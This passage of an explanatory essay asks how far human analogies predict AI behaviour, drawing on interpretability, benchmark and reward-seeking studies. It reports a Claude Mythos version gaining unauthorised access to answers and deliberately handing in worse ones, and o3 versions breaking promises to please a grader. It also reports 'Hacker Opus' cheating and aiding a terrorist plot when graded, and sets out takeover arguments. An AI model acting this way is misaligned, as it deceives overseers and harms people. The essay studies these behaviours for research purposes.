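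Studies from 2025 found similar patterns in other models of that period. In one test from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded natural text correctly 36% of the time and random strings 20% of the time. When asked to shift "udnler coptzh" back by three letters, it answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second string is correct, but GPT-4o gave the English word "ranker" instead of the correct "rakibo", which is not a word. *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested often got names wrong on two of the harder ciphers, as the theory predicts, since a name is hard to guess from the rest of a message.

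*The Shared Word* (November 2026) suggests that output familiarity still matters for both people and networks. The study gave Dutch word puzzles to people and to a range of models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both found answers easier when they were common words or had encyclopedia pages with many views. A forecast based on people would have correctly predicted this and some of the models' mistakes, since the good models and the best human solver usually went wrong by finding a word that fitted only one or two of the clues.

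The effect has weakened in the tasks where researchers first found it, and people show some of it too. The idea that a person would decode every message equally well may partly be an example of Buckner's anthropofabulation, because someone who expects "Annabeth" can also misread "Annathon". The remaining difference is one of degree and probably matters most for exact strings that nobody would guess, such as serial numbers or unusual surnames.

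### Easy questions in 2026

By late 2026, the leading models could solve research problems in mathematics but still made mistakes on questions most adults would find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested for such mistakes with 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

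The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, those models averaged 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only about 89% of the time. But if an adult counts the mugs in one photograph correctly, people usually assume that the same adult could do it again, or could count plates. One success is weaker evidence of reliability for a network than for a person, so a forecaster who judges a network as if it were a person will expect too much.

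The exam does not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and they kept only questions where a failure would look absurd. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* asks the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, so the new questions will also be selected for model failures. It also reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

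About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Two other studies from November 2026 also found weaknesses in visual perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models got between 4.6% and 27.5% of the counting questions right. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the failures, most often because the model misjudged depth. Clicking or dragging at the wrong time, or missing what happened on the screen, caused only 7.4%.

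Some of the CAPTCHAs required mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object. Misperception caused 35 of the models' 63 failures on these tasks. When a person with good eyesight fails such a task, we usually blame the mental manipulation, so diagnosing a model the same way would often lead us to fix the wrong problem.

Input familiarity could explain some of this. People spend their lives reaching for cups and judging distances, while a network learns about depth mostly from flat images, and captions seldom mention which mug has no steam. However, none of the three studies tested this explanation, and the cause might instead be how a model converts a picture into a form it can process. One could test the familiarity explanation by training a model on many more scenes of this kind and checking whether it improved on new ones.

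### Situations that no person has been in

A forecaster can at least ask a person to try a task that involves images or ciphers. But a language model also faces circumstances that no person has faced, and the closest human cases differ from them in ways that affect the prediction.

One such circumstance is having no lasting memory. Many chatbots start each conversation with no record of earlier ones, unless someone supplies notes. Suppose the shop's complaints model gives in to an improper plea for a refund 1% of the time, and a customer makes the plea in 400 separate conversations. If the tries are independent, the chance at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{400}$, or about 98%. A clerk who gave in just as rarely would recognise the customer by the third visit and become suspicious. The owner who thinks of a clerk will therefore underestimate the risk from repeated tries, even though the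 estimate for a single conversation was right. People with severe amnesia are a closer comparison, but even they usually have decades of memories from before the injury.

Thousands of copies of one model can also run at once. In a shop with a hundred human clerks, some are soft-hearted and others strict, so a story that persuades one may fail with the next. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a story that works on one will probably work on most of the others, even though random choices in producing text can make their outputs vary. Treating the copies as a hundred different people makes a shop staffed by them seem safer than it is, because it assumes that their errors will average out.

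Retraining is even harder to compare to human experience. People change through persuasion, education or punishment, and they usually remember that somebody tried to change them. A developer can alter a model's weights directly, and the altered model may have no record of it. To predict how a model will act when it learns that its developers plan to retrain it, someone might compare retraining to brain surgery, a new job or a religious conversion. These analogies suggest different answers, and no person has been retrained in this way. The human-prediction premise is therefore weak here, whether or not the familiarity premise holds.

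A message about retraining can be a familiar input to a network, with a familiar response, even though no person has been in that position. Science fiction has many machines that learn of plans to alter them or shut them down, and alignment researchers have written at length about what such machines might do. In this case, a forecaster might learn more from reading the stories than from imagining how it would feel to receive the message. The network might also treat the message as a test, since tests of AI systems often describe similar situations.

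### Rare in life, common in text

Text is a poor record of how often people do things. Most office disputes end in grumbling, but people are much more likely to write a novel about one that ends in blackmail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blackmail follows one in 100,000 real disputes and one in 500 of those that people write about. A network that learned only from text would then assign blackmail 200 times its real probability. Text probably overrepresents confessions, betrayals and noble sacrifices too. A forecaster who relies on real human frequencies will underestimate how readily a network produces such acts, especially if the situation reads like the opening of a story.

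People constantly do things that leave little trace in writing, such as deciding not to reply, asking the person at the next desk, or going home and looking again in the morning. Transcripts usually leave out how long people hesitated. Someone who expects a model to stop and check, because a sensible employee would, may be expecting behavior that was rare in the model's pre-training text.

Post-training changes how often a model encounters different kinds of output. Developers can train a model on many examples of admitting ignorance or asking before it deletes a file, until such responses are more familiar to it than to most people. The frequency of a response in human writing is therefore only a starting point for estimating how familiar it is to the model, and is least useful for behaviour that developers have trained heavily.

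## Human-like behaviour from non-human reasoning

A forecaster who has allowed for differences in familiarity can still be wrong, because a person and a network may reach the same answers by different processes, which can then give different answers on new cases. A fisherman's predictions of when the harbour will be full can match a printed tide table for years. If someone builds a breakwater, the fisherman will watch the water and revise his predictions, while the table will still give the old times. The main objection to the resemblance premise is that a network may be more like the table than the fisherman.

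People who raise this objection often call networks alien, which can mean at least three things. A network has an alien mechanism, or alien reasoning, if it gets from input to output by steps a person wouldn't take. It has alien concepts if it sorts the world into groups people don't use, as some image classifiers do when they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. It has alien motives if it steers towards outcomes no person would care about.

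Any of these can occur without the others. A pocket calculator works in binary, but a careful accountant's answer still predicts what it will display very well. A man who gives up his career to collect traffic cones has a strange motive, but an ordinary brain and an ordinary concept of a traffic cone. People arguing about AI often confuse the three, usually by inferring strange motives from evidence of strange mechanisms.

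### Addition with angles

The best-understood non-human mechanism is in a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs as training data. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network instead turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with trigonometry.

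A twelve-hour clock shows how this works. To add 7 and 8, treat each hour as 30 degrees, so that 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, then multiplies them:

$$\cos(210°+240°) = \cos 210°\cos 240° - \sin 210°\sin 240° = 0.43 - 0.43 = 0$$

$$\sin(210°+240°) = \sin 210°\cos 240° + \cos 210°\sin 240° = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1$$

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or three o'clock. No step involves checking whether 15 is more than 12, because 450° and 90° point in the same direction.

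The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours they would score 0.998. The network separates them by using several clock hands that turn at different speeds. Here is the sum again with a second hand that turns five times as fast:

| Possible answer | Slow hand | Fast hand | Total score |
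|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The remaining hours all score 0 or less. Nanda's network used five hands.

A forecaster who expects this network to add like a person will predict its correct answers but not its mistakes. When the correct answer is 3, a child who miscounts by one gets 2 or 4, but a little noise in the scores of the two-handed version would be more likely to produce 1 or 5.

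The network had also used a different mechanism earlier in training, when it memorised the pairs in its training data and failed on all the others. It built the method with angles only after much more training, and then started to get new pairs right. Its answers on the training pairs were the same before and after, so nobody could have used those answers to tell the two mechanisms apart. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to a different trigonometric method, so even two networks with the same answers may not share a mechanism.

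Some of this strangeness comes from the training, though. The network started with 113 arbitrary symbols and no information that 5 comes after 4. A person who had to learn the same table from meaningless symbols wouldn't use schoolbook addition either.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

A large language model's training text includes many explanations of how to add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, using features they could label, and followed which features influenced which.

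Researchers found that the model adds the two numbers using paths that work in parallel. One path estimates the total at about 92. Another works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Claude had learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but its method for doing them came from whatever weight adjustments improved its predictions, and nothing in training forces the two to agree. A model's explanation of its own reasoning may therefore be a human analogy, and shouldn't count as separate evidence that the model reasons like a person.

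People who are quick at mental arithmetic also estimate the sum and check the last digit, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give plausible but false accounts of their own thinking. For two-digit sums, it hardly matters to a forecaster whether a model uses this method or the schoolbook one, since a poor estimate and a forgotten carry both tend to give an answer that is off by ten. The difference matters more for long numbers. Someone who follows the schoolbook method can add forty-digit numbers on paper, whereas a rough estimate and a last digit leave most of the digits unknown. A model can also write out the schoolbook steps and follow them, so the forecast depends on whether it has to answer at once.

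### Agents with nobody to imitate

If networks get human concepts only from human text, a network trained without it should have strange concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is a good test of this, because it started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and improved only by playing against itself.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that human players use and found many, including material and king safety. It seems that these concepts are useful in chess whoever is playing, which supports the idea of natural abstractions. However, AlphaZero reached them differently, trying nearly every opening before narrowing its choices, whereas human players started with a narrow range of openings and broadened it over centuries.

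Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were missing from human games. They gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on some of these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving puzzles of the same kind. So people can sometimes learn a network's concept even when no person had it before.

KataGo, a Go program that also learned mainly by self-play, differed more seriously from human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captured the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned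 the strategy and beat KataGo himself.

KataGo can beat the world's best Go players, but it can fail to notice when a large group of stones is about to die. A person that strong would certainly notice, and KataGo's thousands of brilliant games gave people reason to expect the same of it. The flaw came to light only because someone searched for a position in which KataGo and a person would judge danger differently.

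### Reasoning text that people can't read

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show the mechanism directly. Reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer, so the reasoning stays readable only while that helps the network get high scores, or at least doesn't get in the way. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, this way, starting from a base model. The model's reasoning switched between languages and was hard to read. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in the next version, accuracy fell slightly.

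OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published odder examples later that year. In tests of OpenAI's o3, some of the reasoning repeated words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" in combinations that make no sense in English. Between the repetitions, one transcript included text about whether to give a false answer and whether anyone could see the reasoning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that these transcripts gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind, though he thinks how to interpret them is an open question.

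The odd words could be a private shorthand, in which case the thoughts behind them might be ordinary. They could also be leftovers that became more common because they happened to appear in high-scoring attempts, even though they contribute nothing to the reasoning. Or the model may have got stuck in a loop. One way to find out is to replace the words with others and check whether the final answer changes. Until someone tests a given transcript this way, the garbling shows only that a reader can't check whether the reasoning resembles a person's.

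Legible reasoning can also be hard to use. OpenAI describes models that, by the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities, reasoned so elaborately about how they were being tested or scored that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was being evaluated. Models' reasoning can also be incomplete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested two versions of o3 saved during training on tasks where they could pursue a high score at the expense of what people wanted. They mentioned the grader, the program that scores the output, in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

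### The argument from alien drives

Strange mechanisms matter most to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book goes from how developers train AI systems to what the systems will want. Carlsmith reconstructs their main argument roughly like this:

1. AI systems built by anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behaviour in training.
2. What such a system would want most is a world that people would find worthless.
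3. A superintelligent system could get that world, because it could take over and then optimise very hard for what it wanted.

If developers build superintelligence using anything like current methods, it will take over and create a future that contains nothing people value.

Carlsmith doubts the first premise but doesn't reject it. His main reason for doubt is that a language model acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness in pre-training, well before its final motives form. Early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness around which natural selection could have built a motive. Carlsmith grants, as Byrnes would insist, that a network can have a concept without being motivated by it. He claims only that a motive is more likely to form around a concept the network already has.

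He also complains that pessimists treat the evidence unevenly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and many people took this as a sign that alignment is hard. If so, every chatbot that doesn't threaten its users is a sign that alignment is easier than they thought. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of major new models would have such an episode if their drives were alien, and 10% if they were not. One episode multiplies the odds of alien drives by 3, and each model without one multiplies them by 70/90. After one episode and five models without one, the odds are slightly lower than at the start.

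Good behaviour should raise our confidence that a model has human-like drives, but how much depends on how likely a model with alien drives would be to behave the same way. If a model with alien drives would also behave well whenever it expected someone to score it, good behaviour under testing would be about equally likely in both cases and would barely change the odds.

Carlsmith also points out that the bad behaviour so far has mostly had motives that people can recognise, such as finishing the task or avoiding shutdown. One example is a case that Højmark and colleagues cite, in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in deliberately worse ones because a perfect score would look suspicious, much as a pupil who copies the answers might add a few mistakes.

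People's motives are a tangle too, so a tangle of separate habits isn't alien in itself. Still, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would turn out to be very strange if we understood them, so he spends most of his essay on what would follow if they are.

### Does an imperfect copy have to be a disaster?

Carlsmith thinks the argument that strange drives lead to disaster assumes an AI system's motives have to be exactly right. That might be true of a system that would rule the universe and reshape it to suit its values, but nearly any person would fail that standard too. He wants developers to aim for systems that follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power, and less exact motives might be enough for that.

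He draws a comparison with image classifiers, which recognise cats by methods that are in some respects alien, as adversarial images show. They still classify most new photographs of cats correctly, including many unlike their training photographs. He imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. The second system might still be honest in every situation it meets. Two honest people can also disagree about unusual cases without either being dishonest.

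A forecaster can't conclude much from the fact that a network will generalise imperfectly. For a disaster to happen, the network must go wrong on an input it will actually get, in a situation where it has dangerous options, and it must do so by seeking power rather than, say, producing nonsense. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares argue well that the network will generalise imperfectly, but do too little to show that it will fail in this way.

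The same gap appears in their argument about ambition. They reason that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. If each of 50 independent drives had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. But this shows only that something in the system would favour a takeover. Most bank clerks would like more money but don't rob the bank, because they dislike stealing and might get caught. Carlsmith argues that an AI system's other motives could likewise outweigh an open-ended one, particularly if people have left it few easy ways to take over.

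### What strong search changes

A good reply to the classifier comparison is that a classifier usually gets photographs that nobody chose to fool it, whereas a capable planner searches many possible plans for the one that scores best. If the planner wrongly counts some bad plans as acceptable, its search for high-scoring plans will tend to find them. KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents but lost nearly every game to an opponent that had searched for its weakness.

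Suppose, for illustration, that a system's sense of honesty rejects all but one in 10,000 of the dishonest plans that would help the system. If that sense of honesty stays equally good, the chance that at least one such plan gets through is about 0.1% when the system considers ten of them, 63% when it considers 10,000, and over 99.99% when it considers 100,000. These figures assume that whether one plan gets through is independent of whether the others do, which is doubtful.

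Carlsmith makes the same distinction between recognising an unusual cat and producing the most cat-like image possible. The second task should need a much closer match to the human concept. He hopes that refusing to go rogue is more like recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. Even if a system did look for the "schmonest" action, the most honest one by its own non-human concept of honesty, the result might be bizarre without involving any attempt to gain power.

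This helps with one half of the problem. A system that pursues a long-term goal within such limits still has a reason to look for plans that the limits narrowly fail to rule out. Alignment researchers call such a plan the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real difficulty, but notes that it would also affect a system with perfectly human scruples. If so, the difficulty comes more from searching through many plans than from the system being unlike a human. For example, a client who asks one honest tax adviser for a return will probably get an honest one, but picking the return with the lowest tax bill from 100,000 that honest advisers would be willing to sign may turn up something that no honest person would have thought of.

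Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to be in radically new situations all the time, because it is cleverer and has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a big jump by raising a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it thoroughly before giving it any. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on powerful systems with alien motives. He adds that extensive testing on new kinds of input, as well as likeness to people, can give confidence about what a system will do. Forecasters should give human analogies less weight as the search gets more intense, even if the network closely resembles a person in everyday decisions.

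### Predicting from training pressure

Nobody in this dispute offers a method for predicting which motives a particular network will have. One possible approach is to ask which behaviours its training makes more common, rather than what the network resembles.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends the term "cognitive pattern" for describing what a network has learned. Betley, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, adopts an existing definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI system that influences what the system does. Training can strengthen or weaken these patterns. A pattern might be a whole character or as small as a rule for picking up litter when it comes into view, so using the term doesn't require assuming that the network is like a person or unlike one.

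A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, gives the size of the change. If $z$ records whether an output has some trait and $w$ is the weight that training gives that output, then in its simplest form

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}},$$

where the bars mark averages. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and five are correct. Four of the correct attempts sound confident, as does one of the wrong ones, so the confident share is 50%. If training counts each correct attempt twice, the confident share rises to 9 out of 15, or 60%. The formula agrees, since the covariance is 0.15 and the average weight is 1.5. Nobody rewarded confidence. It became more common because it tended to come with correct answers.

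*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this first on a toy learner that earns reward only for a hidden quality of its actions. The actions also had a second trait, which had no effect on reward but had an adjustable correlation with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and died out when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both results. When none of the available actions had the trait, it could neither rise nor fall.

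Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the network already does at least occasionally. In a language model, that depends at first on pre-training, so human writing still has an important role. A forecaster could use human behaviour to guess what the model might do, and the scoring to guess which of those behaviours training will strengthen.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a fuller framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. For example, working out what the grader rewards can help on all of a hundred tasks, while a habit that helps on only one of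 them gets reinforced about 1% of the time.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. Reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start of training and still become dominant by the end if the training is varied enough. Most people would expect a broad education to make a student who cared only about marks think about them less.

### Testing for reward-seeking

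Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. Writing a prompt in which they disagree doesn't work well, because some models, including GPT-5.5, recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the users.

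The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training. They generated thousands of news articles, style guides, meeting transcripts and other documents describing a fictional world. In one version of this world, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version, these preferences are reversed. The documents never described how an AI system behaves, so that the model would have no such behaviour to copy. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version, gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used list comprehensions.

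Setting the grader against another party turned out to be essential. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often assumed that everyone else shared it. With two opposed parties, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $R_1$ is how often a model uses the style when it believes that the grader favours it, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when it believes that the other party does. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which was which.

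They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

Another test was about honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

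| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading those that described a grader that rewards finishing. So it could keep its word nearly every time, but mostly did so when it believed this would score well. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both mentioned honesty often.

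These results cover programming tasks and one family of models, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training of a released product. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also stresses that reward is only one of several things a model could pursue and still score well in training, and that models are far from certain to end up with any such motive.

### Where the forecasts differ

A human analogy can account for the broken promise if the forecaster chooses the right person. A student desperate to pass an exam might keep or break a promise depending on which the scoring software rewarded, though a conscientious professional would not. It is harder to find a human analogy for the change over training. People usually expect apprentices to think less about the examiner as they master the trade, but o3 became more sensitive to its grader as it became more capable.

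The forecasts also differ about how far bad behaviour spreads. If cheating in training shows what sort of character the Assistant is, its behaviour should get worse in every kind of situation. If training has instead strengthened a strategy of finding out what scores well, the change should appear only where something looks like a score.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on the most flawed tasks they could find. The resulting "Hacker Opus" enthusiastically hacked and cheated on tests. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved as well as the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would give such help if the prompt said that its response would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

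That is close to what we would expect from training pressure. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, by contrast, a model that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute repeated that earlier experiment on open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was much less consistent. A human analogy could also explain Hacker Opus, since many people who bluff at poker are honest with their friends. But it is less clear that anyone would have chosen that analogy, rather than comparing the model to a crook, before seeing the result.

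Good behaviour also spreads. OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and that training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating elsewhere. A model whose character had become more decent in general would show these results, but so would one that had only got better at guessing what its graders like, or one that had learned which kinds of cheating get caught. That last possibility means a low rate of visible cheating doesn't settle the matter either. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports such a rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in only 0.8% of attempts across 25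 scenarios.

Contrastive training of the kind Højmark's group used could separate these explanations. If the truthful model stayed truthful after coming to believe that its grader preferred flattery, its honesty would no longer depend on the score, and comparing it to an honest person would be much safer.

Predicting behaviour from training pressure has limits too, because some situations have no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker's target is then undefined. The model might carry on as if someone were scoring it, or fall back on the persona it learned from human writing. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also raises the possibility that pursuing reward would stop making sense to a deployed model, which would then start to reflect on what to pursue instead. A forecaster can't tell which of these will happen from what scores well, and may have little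 to go on except what the characters the network is likely to adopt would do when nobody was watching.

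## Tests of predictions that treat a network as a person

Researchers can test whether human analogies lead to accurate predictions about a network without first knowing how the network works. They ask people to predict what the network will do, run it, and count the wrong predictions. A wrong prediction counts against the analogy whichever premise was false, but the count doesn't show which one it was.

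Some predictions concern a model's ability, such as whether it will answer a question correctly after getting the previous one right. Others concern its character, such as whether it will turn down a gamble after calling itself cautious. The two kinds of prediction can fail for different reasons. The tests of ability have clearer right answers, but they mostly used models that are now several generations old.

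### From one answer to the next

Someone who sees a friend solve a hard chemistry problem will expect the friend to solve an easy one, but will learn nothing about how well the friend speaks French. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people draw such conclusions about language models.

Let $b(x \mid f)$ be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly. After the person has seen the model answer another question, $x'$, the belief becomes $b(x \mid x', f)$. Vafa and colleagues call the rule that produces the new belief the human generalisation function. (The learner here is the person watching, not the network.) The belief change is the difference:

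$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

In their online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. Its questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and it produced 18,972 examples.

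Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's minds. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find pairs that would, and showed participants more of those. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, so people's conclusions about models must follow some regular pattern. A wrong answer usually had more effect than a right one. BERT's predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

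### When a stronger model does worse

People's predictions about a language model can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The weaker of two models can do only the arithmetic. The user notices this and gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all of them correctly. The stronger model can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus. Since people learn single-variable calculus first and find it easier, the user trusts this model with all 300 questions. It answers 200 correctly, or 67%.

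The stronger model is at least as good on every question, yet its record in use is worse. Whether the user is worse off with it depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer has value 1 and a wrong one does harm $c$, the stronger model's net value to the user is $200 - 100c$ and the weaker one's is 100, so the weaker model is better only if $c$ is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's confidence matched a model's answers with

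$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, $b$ is the person's confidence, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to mistakes. They then averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 suits a user who will rely on a model once they are 50% sure of it, while setting it to 99 suits a user who has to be 99% sure. These are some of the results, where higher is better:

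| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models in the first two columns and the worst in the last. This reversal is easy to overinterpret. When $\alpha$ is 99, right answers barely affect the score, which is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. People were a little over 60% confident in those wrong answers for both Alpaca and GPT-4, and their confidence was only a point or two higher for GPT-4. GPT-4 also gains almost nothing from making fewer mistakes, because the score averages over each model's own mistakes.

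Another problem is that nobody watched GPT-4 and then predicted its next answer. Instead, BERT estimated people's beliefs from the two questions and whether the model had got the first one right. People's estimated confidence therefore rises more for a model that is usually right, even on the questions it goes on to fail. The same would happen with a very good student, so the reversal alone doesn't show that GPT-4 is unlike a person.

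Some individual failures are more convincing. Llama-2 correctly calculated a quantity in economics but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with nearly the same wording. Survey participants who saw the successes became more confident that Llama-2 would correctly answer the questions it then failed.

### The same habit applied to people

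A smaller experiment in the same paper compares predictions about models with predictions about people. Participants saw answers to questions in school chemistry and logical deduction, and predicted whether whoever gave each answer would get another question right. Vafa and colleagues told them that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which were which, so different expectations of people and machines couldn't explain a difference in accuracy.

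When participants were more than 70% confident that an answer would be right, people answered correctly more often than the models did. When participants were less than 30% confident, people answered incorrectly more often than the models did. Participants' more confident predictions about people were more accurate, but their confidence in predictions about models had no clear relationship to accuracy.

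This is good evidence, for those two subjects, that a habit that works on people works less well on language models, though only fifteen people supplied the human answers. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan suggests that people may get better at predicting models by using them more.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Teachers rightly learn more from some answers than from others. In this example, with invented numbers, a teacher wants to know whether a pupil is strong or weak:

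| What the pupil does | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 for strong |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for strong |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 10 to 1 for weak |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 2.25 to 1 for weak |

This reasoning depends on knowing which problems are hard for the one who attempts them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people wrongly apply it to AI by assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They call this human projection. In their model, someone judges a task's difficulty for AI to be

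$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda \delta_H + (1 - \lambda)\delta_A,$$

where $\delta_H$ is its difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its real difficulty for AI, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the person projects. At $\lambda = 1$, the person goes entirely by human difficulty.

The experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. Dreyfuss and Raux measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, and its success did not correlate with how difficult the problems were for people. They asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on individual problems and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's success, and neither group knew about the other.

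| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
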